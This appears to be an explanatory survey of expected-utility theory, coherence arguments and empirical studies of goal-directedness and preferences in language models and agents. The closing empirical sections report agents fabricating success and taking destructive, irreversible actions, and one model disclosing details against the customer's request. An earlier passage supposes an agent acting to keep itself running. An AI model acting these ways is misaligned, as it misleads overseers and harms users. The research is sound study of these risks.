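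A utility function can also cover only a limited domain. A chess program that only compares legal moves in the current game can beat any human player. It won't steal computing power or threaten its opponent, even though both might help it win, because neither is among the options it compares.

But if the trading program maximises its total points over an unlimited career, it has a reason to keep itself running, and it might skip a point today to earn more later. For the same reason, a robot whose goal is to twitch for as long as possible is much more worrying than a robot that just twitches.

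Whether developers will build agents like these is a practical question. It is often easier to train a system on results than on whether its actions are acceptable. A trading firm, for example, knows its profit every day but may wait years for a court to rule on a trade. Developers could train an unrestricted agent and then train a second one to imitate it with exceptions, but that might double the cost. It also requires running the unrestricted agent first, so it doesn't help if that agent is already dangerous. However, most customers don't want a program that will do anything for profit. These incentives may change as people give agents broader tasks. They are consistent with expected-utility theory but don't follow from it.

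### Whether coherence pushes agents towards goals

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function but thinks Shah's conclusion is less important than it looks. Grace argues that coherence matters if it makes some kinds of behaviour more likely than others, even if it rules none out.

Her main point is that an agent can look coherent from outside and still be incoherent inside. Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership, whose only extra is morning classes, and accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for what used to cost $5. An outsider could say that the program likes agreeing to offers or talking to gym salespeople. But if it is actually driven by a preference for good memberships and for saving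 money, and it weighs these differently from one decision to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

Grace compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happily sitting and talking. The other wants to go out but can't agree on whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

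The pressure to become coherent can come from the agent, from developers who want to fix wasteful behaviour, or from competition with less wasteful agents. Grace expects this pressure to make agents more goal-directed, because an agent that becomes coherent will probably stay close to where it began. If an agent sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes for fifteen, it is likely to settle on a rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one exact sequence of red and blue balls, or something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin. Once its rate is steady, it stops undoing its own trades and gets more of what it wanted.

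Grace presents these as plausible guesses and doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. Humans still make incoherent choices in Allais's example after hundreds of thousands of years of pressure. The argument may not apply at all to a system with nothing like preferences inside it. And a system that consistently values red balls at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days isn't incoherent, so it has no reason of its own to change. (Its owner might, on seeing Tuesday's bill.)

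Her reply weakens the step from "the axioms permit anything" to "we should expect anything". But the prediction comes mostly from her assumption that AI systems with anything like preferences will start out caring about ordinary things like money, points and clicks. Shah agrees that no one would build the twitching robot, so the two differ less than their titles suggest, and both arguments depend on facts about how people make AI systems.

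### Whether simplicity picks out the real goal

Another reply is to accept only utility functions that give a short description of the agent. The forum post *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) proposes that a system is goal-directed if treating it as an expected-utility maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. A program to predict the twitching robot could print "twitch" over and over, or it could model the whole universe and work out which action has the consequences that the robot's twitches actually have. The second program is much longer and predicts no better, so the robot isn't goal-directed by this definition. A chess program is goal-directed, because thinking about how to win is a far quicker way to predict its moves than working through its code by hand.

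In the comments, Shah objects that this proves too much. Many people's best model of their laptop is that it pursues some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Another commenter points out that the definition does little to show whether a proposed AI design would deceive people. To find out whether the utility model predicts the system best, someone has to work out how the system behaves, and by then they could have answered the question about deception directly.

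Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made a similar idea precise. They describe a system either as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. Each description starts with a probability of one half. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D),

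where G is the average probability of the observed behaviour over all the goals on a list, and D is its average over all the device rules. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is much easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its enormous table of numbers, even if it plays without searching ahead.

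An observer can use this to tell whether the language of goals is useful, given a list of possible goals and an assumption about how well the agent pursues them. Without such assumptions, simplicity doesn't determine what the goal is. For example, the description "it wants to make whatever move a player who wants to win would make" is only slightly longer than "it wants to win at Go", and it is another instance of Shah's construction.

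Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general result about explaining a person's behaviour as a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including the person's biases. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A program that produces such a pair can be extended to compute the person's policy by running the planner on the reward. A few more lines of code then produce a second pair, in which the reward is 1 for each action the policy takes and the planner picks the action with the largest immediate reward. In any reasonable programming language, this empty explanation is therefore almost as short as the shortest one.

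Reversing both parts gives an explanation of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite and is very bad at getting it. The pair that people would recognise as correct is probably longer than the empty ones because it has to specify biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally but don't prove it.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that an observer can't infer a person's preferences without assumptions about what people want or how they plan, and can't get these assumptions from behaviour alone. The observer in the paper already knows the person's whole policy, meaning what they would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to predict. An observer of a new AI system has seen only some of its behaviour, and has to choose between explanations that may disagree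 about what it will do in other situations.

### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming that the agent pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. The observer doesn't assume that the agent is competent. For each level of expected utility the agent could reach, the method takes the most random policy that reaches it, then uses whichever of these policies best predicts the agent's actions.

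For example, suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The mouse can tell which side and goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best prediction is also 0.8, and its average score in natural logarithms is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it, because the measure doesn't distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it.

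Doubling every utility doesn't change the score. An agent always scores 0 for utility functions over things it can't affect, so a twitching robot has no goal-directedness towards a parcel in another building. The score is also lower when the goal is easy. In a small simulated world with a cliff, the researchers widened the target from one square to four and measured the best policy for each. The score for the actual target fell because more policies would have succeeded, which made success weaker evidence of trying.

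If the observer lets utility depend on the agent's own actions, however, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goal-directedness, including the twitching robot's. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. The measure avoids Shah's problem only when the observer decides which variables could be the goal. If the observer leaves out the variable the agent pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

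The score also applies only to the situations in which the agent acted. Suppose the cheese is always on a yellow plate during the tests. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants yellow plates get the same score for both goals, so the observer can't tell which mouse will go after cheese on a blue plate.

### What evidence about training would have to supply

One way to distinguish the two mice is to change the consequences of their actions and see whether they adapt. *Discovering Agents* (2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt in this way. A finished thermostat fails the test, because it would keep switching the heating on in the cold even if someone rewired the heating to cool the room. An AI system that has finished training generally fails too, since its policy no longer changes, though retraining it with the new consequences would produce a different policy. The paper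 concludes that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

Predicting what such a system will do therefore requires evidence about what training made it respond to. Knowing the reward isn't enough, because a reward for reaching cheese on yellow plates would train both mice equally well. Researchers have to separately vary things that always occurred together in training, and examining the system's internals also helps.

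*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI. The model could see the whole of a walled grid and had to move one step at a time to a goal square. It made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

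The researchers then removed the door and left the now useless key. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. When there were two equally short routes to the goal, the model picked up a useless key on one of them in about 67% of runs. A utility function for reaching the goal square doesn't predict this. A theorist could make the function fit again by adding some utility for keys afterwards, but it would not have predicted the behaviour.

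Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with approximate positions for the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. This helps to distinguish a bad goal from an inaccurate map, because a wrong turn may not be evidence of a different goal if the map puts the goal in the wrong place.

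For more capable systems, the evidence would also have to show what a goal covers. A trading program whose goal includes keeping its own trades legal and one whose only goal is profit can have identical records if the first never had to forgo profit to obey the law. To tell them apart, developers would need to know whether training ever made lawful trading the less profitable choice, and what the program did when it was. Assessing Grace's argument would require different evidence about how heavily training penalises waste and whether removing waste leaves a limit on the program's actions intact, since a program might come to treat the limit itself as waste.

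## Whether capable agents must fit the model, and how far present ones do

A theory of expected-utility maximisers helps with AI safety only if AI systems are maximisers, or close to it. The best-known reason to expect this is the coherence argument: an agent whose choices fit no utility function will eventually waste something it wants, and a very capable agent wouldn't do that.

### The argument from waste

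The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on the explanatory website Arbital. It starts with someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Suppose she has a slice of mushroom pizza and a dollar, and will pay a cent to swap her topping for one she prefers. She pays a cent to swap mushrooms for pineapple, another to swap pineapple for onions, and a third to swap onions for mushrooms. She is back to a mushroom slice but has 97 cents, and after 33 rounds she has one cent left.

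This is a money pump, which requires someone to exploit the agent. Yudkowsky gives an example that requires no exploiter, in which a hospital administrator with a fixed budget wants only to save as many lives as possible. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives, while a liver transplant for one child costs $1 million. If the administrator pays for the transplant and turns down ten machines, the same money could have saved 30 people instead of one. To rule out every such improvement, the administrator must spend as if each life had the same price, leaving aside items too expensive for what remains of the budget. The administrator needn't have a price in mind, and may find the idea of one repugnant.

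The reasoning also applies to an agent that wants several things. Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and an orange, so she is worse off however much she likes oranges. She lost three apples because she bought two oranges at four apples each and sold them for two and three.

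Incoherent beliefs also make an agent accept trades that are certain to lose. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails a probability of 0.7 will value a promise of 0.8 apples on either result at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They will therefore trade a whole apple for the promise and lose 0.2 apples however the coin lands.

For the independence axiom, Yudkowsky uses a variant of Allais's example. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first preceded by a coin toss, where the player gets nothing on heads and the game goes ahead on tails. Suppose a switch selects the prize and is initially set to the $1 million. Before the toss, the player pays a cent to move it to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, the player faces the first choice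 and pays another cent to move the switch back. This loss does depend on a lack of foresight, since a player who expects to make the second payment can see that the first is wasted.

Yudkowsky presents these examples as glimpses of a large family of theorems that all point to the same structure, rather than as proofs. He argues that no rival to expected utility has nearly as many theorems supporting it. He also grants that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But if a very capable AI makes mistakes too subtle for humans to notice, people may still do best to model it as coherent.

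### Preferences with gaps

Unlike the pizza eater, who has one preference too many, an agent that violates completeness has too few, which makes it harder to show that the agent wastes anything.

Suppose A is a week in Rome with $100 of spending money, A− is the same week with $90, and B is a week in the Norwegian mountains. A traveller prefers A to A−, but has no preference between A and B, or between A− and B. If he were indifferent between A and B, losing $10 from the Rome trip would make him prefer B. His lack of preference is therefore a gap, which, unlike indifference, can persist when one option becomes slightly better or worse.

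The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such agents in 1997. The traveller holds a ticket for A. Someone offers him B in exchange, and since he doesn't prefer A, he may accept. Then someone offers him A− for B, and since he doesn't prefer B, he may accept again. He ends up in Rome with $10 less than he could have had.

Unlike the pizza eater, the traveller could have refused either trade without acting against his preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley therefore proposes that agents with gaps in their preferences never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. Once the traveller has given up A for B, this rule forbids him from taking A−, so he keeps B, which he does not consider worse than A.

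Thornley also shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which offers are coming. Suppose an agent has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y, and the rule forbids X because X is worse than A. This would go against the agent's preferences only if Y were worse than X. But then, by transitivity, Y would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have chosen A.

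The rule requires memory, because an AI assistant that doesn't remember earlier sessions could trade A for B on Monday and B for A− on Tuesday.

### Whether a theorem closes the gap

Thornley claims more broadly that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems that show an agent risks choosing a dominated strategy unless it fits the expected-utility model. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

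He goes through the theorems that people usually cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links four axioms to a utility function, but neither it nor Savage's theorem refers to losses. Dutch book theorems, which generalise the example with the overconfident bettor, do concern guaranteed losses, but they only constrain an agent's degrees of belief. Cox's theorem is also only about beliefs.

The closest candidate for a proof that capable agents must maximise expected utility is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky names as the real argument behind his examples. It shows that a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that are above zero for every possible circumstance. However, the theorem assumes that the agent has complete and transitive preferences over what happens in each circumstance, so it can't be a reason to have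 them.

In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of money-pump arguments for the axioms. Thornley replies that these aren't theorems, because they rely on assumptions about how agents choose, including that an agent with gaps won't follow his rule. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms also assume completeness, so an agent with gaps can resist those too.

Yudkowsky had already admitted that his examples weren't proofs, so the lack of a theorem matters less than whether the argument works without one. One way to defend it is to treat preferences as only dispositions to choose, as the philosopher Adam Bales does. He suspects that the money pump for completeness then succeeds. But the rule-following traveller's choice between B and A− depends on what he has turned down, so a utility function can describe his dispositions only if it depends on his history, and utility functions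 that may depend on history can describe any behaviour.

The hospital example is a better defence. Suppose the administrator refuses to rank children's lives against old people's, and considers two changes to the budget. One would save three more children but one fewer old patient, and the other would save three more old patients but one fewer child. Neither change is better for both groups, so the administrator may decline each, even though making both would save two more children and two more old patients.

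Thornley's rule prevents this if the administrator knows that both proposals are coming. Declining the first then means turning down "two more of each", and the rule forbids settling for the original budget afterwards. If the proposals arrive unannounced, the administrator can decline both without breaking the rule, because neither choice is worse than an option already turned down. An administrator who counted one old patient as worth one child would have accepted both changes even without warning.

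Thornley would blame the loss on the administrator's ignorance and not on the gap. That is fair as a point about rationality. But every real agent is ignorant of most of the offers it will get, and a fixed exchange rate is a cheap protection against that. So there is some pressure towards completeness wherever an agent makes many small decisions that could offset each other. The pressure doesn't determine the rate, since any value for an old patient between a third of a child and three children would have led to the same two acceptances. And it has no grip on a large decision that comes up once. (Gaps may also be useful in designing agents that accept shutdown.)

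### Whether it pays to be unexploitable

Bales separately objects that even if violating the axioms makes an agent exploitable, a capable AI won't necessarily satisfy them, because being unexploitable has drawbacks and may have few benefits.

He also finds no money pump against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a cent to avoid any chance of some terrible outcome, whether that chance is 10%, 0.1% or smaller. This doesn't guarantee a loss, though it may look odd. An AI that assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people could reasonably behave this way.

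Company boards provide some evidence about the other axioms. Suppose Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so it has the same circular preferences as the pizza eater. Companies compete hard and have had a long time to abandon majority voting, but many boards still use it. Either nobody exploits these circular preferences, or voting has advantages that make up for the losses.

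One reason may be that a money pump is an inconvenient way to exploit someone, because the exploiter has to know the victim's preferences and be able to supply the goods. Fraudsters lie to their victims instead, and better-informed investors profit by trading with people who know less about the shares. A perfectly coherent AI would still be vulnerable to both.

Removing the incoherence takes work that could instead go into making the system better at finance or at spotting lies. The computation needed for exact maximisation is another reason against it. Bales also describes a case where an AI with circular preferences would be reluctant to build a coherent successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A coherent successor has to drop one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C. It would then use resources to get A instead of C, even though the original AI prefers C.

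The comparison with boards may not apply to AI systems that deal with each other. Bales notes that an adversary with access to a system's code could find exploitable preferences much more easily than one company can find them in another. He also accepts that optimisation will probably push AI systems towards expected utility, most strongly in situations they often face or where exploitation is a real danger. This is close to Grace's view that coherence exerts a force. How strong that force is remains an open question, which can't be settled from the axioms.

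### Fitting utilities to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured how coherent language models already are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the order reversed, since models may favour the first option.

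A model often gives different answers to the same question, so the researchers recorded how often it chose each option. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Here Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. If x has a mean 1 higher than y and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If the fitted numbers also predict choices not used in the fitting, something like a single utility scale describes the answers.

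The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. The rate of circular preferences among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models, whereas random answers would produce them a quarter of the time. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. When models answered questions in their own words, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest ones named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

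Some of the preferences were alarming. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this when asked directly.

The evidence is weakest for completeness. Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisively models chose, and larger models were more decisive. But a model allowed to answer only "A" or "B" cannot express a gap in its preferences, and a 50–50 split could mean either a gap or indifference. To tell which, researchers would have to make one option slightly worse, as in the Rome and Norway example, and see whether the split moves.

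One result is also evidence against coherence. GPT-4o discounted future money hyperbolically, so a delay mattered much more when it was close than when it was far off, and hyperbolic discounting fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. An agent that keeps discounting this way from the present moment can prefer $1,100 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, then a year later prefer the $1,000 immediately to the $1,100 in a month. If it started with the $1,000 option, someone could charge it to switch to the $1,100 and charge it again to switch back.

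### One ranking or several

Variation in a model's answers isn't a fault in itself. *Do large language models rank moral values* (2026) describes a model's choice as a distribution over the two options, and says a researcher needs a standard for how lopsided that distribution must be before calling it a preference. Researchers disagree about what causes the variation. Mazeika and colleagues treat it as noise around a single scale.

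*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether one scale, with the same noise on every item, could produce the choices of seven models with public weights. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. If one such scale produced the answers, a model that usually chose x over y and y over z would choose x over z at least as often as it made either of the other choices. The models fell short of this by more than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the questions fixed.

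This doesn't quite refute the model in *Utility Engineering*, which gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose x, y and z have means of 1, 0 and −1, and that z has a variance of 8.5 while the others have 0.5. The model then predicts that x will be chosen over y 84% of the time but over z only 75%, because z's variance is so much larger. No choice of variances can produce a cycle in which each option is chosen over the next more than half the time, but Chawla and colleagues found such cycles too. GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

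Their explanation also accounts for Bales's company board. If a model follows one consistent ranking on some occasions and a different one on others, the totals can go in a circle. They fitted a mixture of rankings to each model's answers, and the mixture often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of about five rankings and Gemma 4 31B needed one. On jokes, Gemma 4 31B needed about three.

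These rankings could just as well reflect rough rules for guessing as rival sets of values. OLMo 3 7B also needed about five rankings for the populations of American cities, which are a matter of fact. Chawla and colleagues say that the models behave as if they had several rankings, and make no claim about the models' internal workings.

Other tests found less consistency than *Utility Engineering* did. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a person would pay for various flights, flats and hotels. If the person would pay $200 for one room and $150 for another, then $50 should compensate them for taking the second room instead of the first. The models' answers departed widely from this rule, and no single utility function fitted them. Because the answers estimate somebody else's preferences, they are evidence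 about whether an assistant can represent its user consistently, and only indirect evidence about the assistant's own goals.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, asked eight models about things that might matter to an AI, such as deletion, oversight and losing computing power, and varied how much was at stake. Of the 48 combinations of model and topic, only five showed coherence they consider meaningful, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. A model can apparently rank 500 outcomes quite consistently without having stable preferences about its own deletion.

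### From answers to actions

All these studies measure what a model says it would choose. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether those answers predict how hard a model works. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* with seven models and four kinds of outcome, including government policies and saving the lives of people from different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average.

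Next, the models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of other language models compared the two pieces without knowing which version had produced each.

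The preferred outcome made no detectable difference. The panel chose the piece written for that outcome 51.2% of the time, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. But the models were capable of better work. Telling them that the competition was important and that they had to perform well improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the panel chose those pieces 76.8% of the time.

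A conscientious human translator wouldn't work harder for one charity than for another either, so the result doesn't show that the preferences are unreal. But consequences did sometimes affect the models' work. When winning would fund something harmful, the panel chose their work over a version with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. In earlier work that Zhou and Ackerman cite, models' preferences also predicted what they refused and which donations they recommended. Recommending a donation is much closer to answering a question than writing an essay is. A utility function fitted to paired questions may therefore predict a model's answers to similar questions well but its behavior on a task poorly.

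Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, looked at decisions instead. They put nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three scripted situations that each ended in a single choice. In one, an agent that monitors a chemical plant detects a leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but an engineer wants it to intervene at once. In another, an agent must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer of a financial firm asks how it uses personal data, and the agent can answer or just link to the privacy policy.

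The researchers wrote each situation in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran each combination 100 times. They added versions in which everyone involved wanted the same thing and the relevant authority permitted it. That made 10,500 runs per model, which they scored on four conditions:

- Stability: rewording the situation doesn't change how often the model acts.
- Monotonicity: as the stakes rise, the rate of acting moves in one direction or stays put, and doesn't swing back and forth.
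- Decisiveness: the rate is close to 0% or 100%, not to 50%.
- Pareto viability: the model takes the option that everyone wants when there is one.

Monotonicity was usually high. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and situation scored below 0.9, so the models rarely swung back and forth as the stakes rose. But a model also passes this test if the stakes don't affect its behavior, and in the data-privacy situation they had little effect on most models. Stability was much worse. Rewording alone changed the rate of acting by more than 50 percentage points in at least one case for eight of the nine models, and by 99 points in one case for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the data-privacy situation, six of the models acted close to half the time. Doing well in one situation didn't predict doing well in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 overall for the chemical leak and 0.21 for data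 privacy.

These conditions differ from the axioms of expected utility. A maximiser that is indifferent between options could fail decisiveness, and an agent that cared about wording could satisfy all four axioms but fail stability. However, nobody wants an agent that cares about wording, and utilities fitted under one wording would not predict such an agent's behaviour under another.

Pareto viability is the condition closest to Yudkowsky's argument, since failing it means choosing a dominated option. Stability, one of the other conditions, was neither necessary nor sufficient for it. In the data-privacy situation, when everyone wanted the same option, GPT-5.4 chose it every time, though it was unstable and indecisive when the case was open. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured disclosure so consistently that it sometimes disclosed the details even after the legal team had reported errors in them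 and the customer had asked for the link.

Libert and colleagues see two possible explanations for the instability, and their results fit both. The models may have a policy that the wording obscures, in which case training could make them follow it more consistently. Or they may have no underlying policy, only responses that depend on the wording. The test, a single scripted choice, is also simpler than the days of work that people now give to agents.

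### Whether errors in long tasks are systematic

Over a long task, it matters a good deal whether an agent fails by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by losing its way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by running the same task many times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that answers 13 every time has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance because the average answer is correct. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

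They measured this on science and general-knowledge questions, software tasks and questions about safety, using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Models often reason longer on harder questions, so they also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than usual were more incoherent, though about as accurate. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, but an agent can't average over actions it can't undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

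Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about equally or slightly more incoherent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal.

In a forum post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the writer RobertM objects that a ratio can't support this conclusion. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million is almost entirely "incoherent" but hardly ever wrong, while a model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by this measure. He adds that coherence stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments, and that small models are often biased because they lack ability, which says little about what a capable system would aim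 for. A reply on behalf of the paper's authors agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. It suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term.

A second post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments don't establish the conclusion about reasoning length either. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for difficulty, but a model may also reason for longer because it has already gone wrong, in which case the longer reasoning didn't cause the confusion.

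The narrower finding is still useful, but it doesn't test the axioms, because an agent with circular preferences could make exactly the same trades every time and show no variance. The measure also requires a correct answer for comparison, so researchers can't apply it directly to an agent whose goal they don't know.

Studies of complete runs find more of a pattern in the failures. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) examined more than 3,100 runs and found that the mix of errors changed as tasks got longer. Mistakes in planning a subtask spread through later steps, and agents forgot earlier constraints. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also traces most failed runs to an error of reasoning or planning. This pattern is compatible with high variance, because an agent that often plans badly may do so differently each time. To distinguish consistent errors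 from variable ones, researchers would have to restart the same task from the same point and see whether the agent makes the same mistake.

In some of the failures, the agent does seem to be pursuing something. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* also found agents that fabricated their success, and runs that counted as solved even though the agent took destructive, irreversible actions along the way. A measure of error based only on the result would have recorded no error in those runs.

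## Tasks that a single reward number cannot specify

If a score ignores damage along the way, a designer can try to fix it by subtracting points for that damage. The reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton in 2004, implies that a suitable score always exists. It holds that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

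### A fifth axiom

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) states the hypothesis precisely enough to prove results about it. The paper treats a goal as a preference between lotteries over finite histories. One policy is better than another if, at every step from some point onwards, it gives a better lottery over the histories so far. The discount factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, can vary with the event t, which is one observation and the action that follows it.

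On this reading, a reward function exists for a goal exactly when the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the lottery in which event t happens first and lottery A follows. For every event t and all lotteries A and B, the fifth axiom requires

1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · A.

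This is a way to compare the sizes of two differences using only preferences. In terms of utility, it means that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

An earlier event can shrink or remove the difference in value between A and B, but can't enlarge or reverse it. Suppose A is worth 10 to the delivery robot and B is worth 4, and t is a stop to recharge, with a reward of 1 and a factor of 0.5. If the robot recharges first, A is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and B is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the difference falls from 6 to 3. The two gambles in the axiom are then worth 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 4 and 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 10, which both equal 16/3.

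The owner who wants a round trip by a single route violates this axiom but not the other four. Those four are enough to define a kind of reward, which is the change in utility caused by the latest event. But this reward depends on the entire history, so computing it requires remembering the entire history.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows that preferences satisfying the memorylessness axiom and the other four axioms can be specified with only two numbers for each event, a reward and a multiplier. The memorylessness axiom forbids reversals but lets an event enlarge later differences. With ten possible events at each of twenty steps, a designer needs 20 numbers, whereas without the axiom they might need a separate number for each of 10²⁰ histories.

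By the same theorem, designers who write down a reward give up goals that violate its five axioms. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, note that one axiom, completeness, excludes goals involving values that cannot be compared, which some philosophers think is true of happiness and justice. They call the reward hypothesis one of the field's dogmas, though they admit the word is too harsh for it. They want researchers to know what the axioms exclude and to stay open to other ways of describing goals.

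### One best policy or a ranking of all policies

Whether a reward can specify a task also depends on how "task" is defined. If a task is a single policy that picks a definite action in every state, some reward always specifies it, as with the twitching robot. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use one such reward, which subtracts 1 for each action that departs from the policy.

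A single reward cannot specify some tasks that call for a random policy or a set of policies. No reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because if mixing the three moves is optimal, so is always playing any one of them. A reward also cannot single out the policies that obey "always go in the same direction". If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal, then going left in some places and right in others is optimal too.

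A reward that identifies only the best policy isn't much use if training never finds that policy, and in complex environments it usually doesn't. Suppose the best policy carries a parcel over a bridge, and the reward is −1 for each wrong action. A robot that takes five harmless wrong turns and then delivers the parcel scores −5. A robot that drops the parcel in the river and then stands still scores higher, at −1, because standing still is the correct action once there is nothing left to deliver.

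Skalse and Abate therefore define a task as a ranking of all policies. A reward expresses the task only if it ranks all policies in the same order. They prove three theorems about tasks that no reward can express by this stricter standard.

### Several objectives

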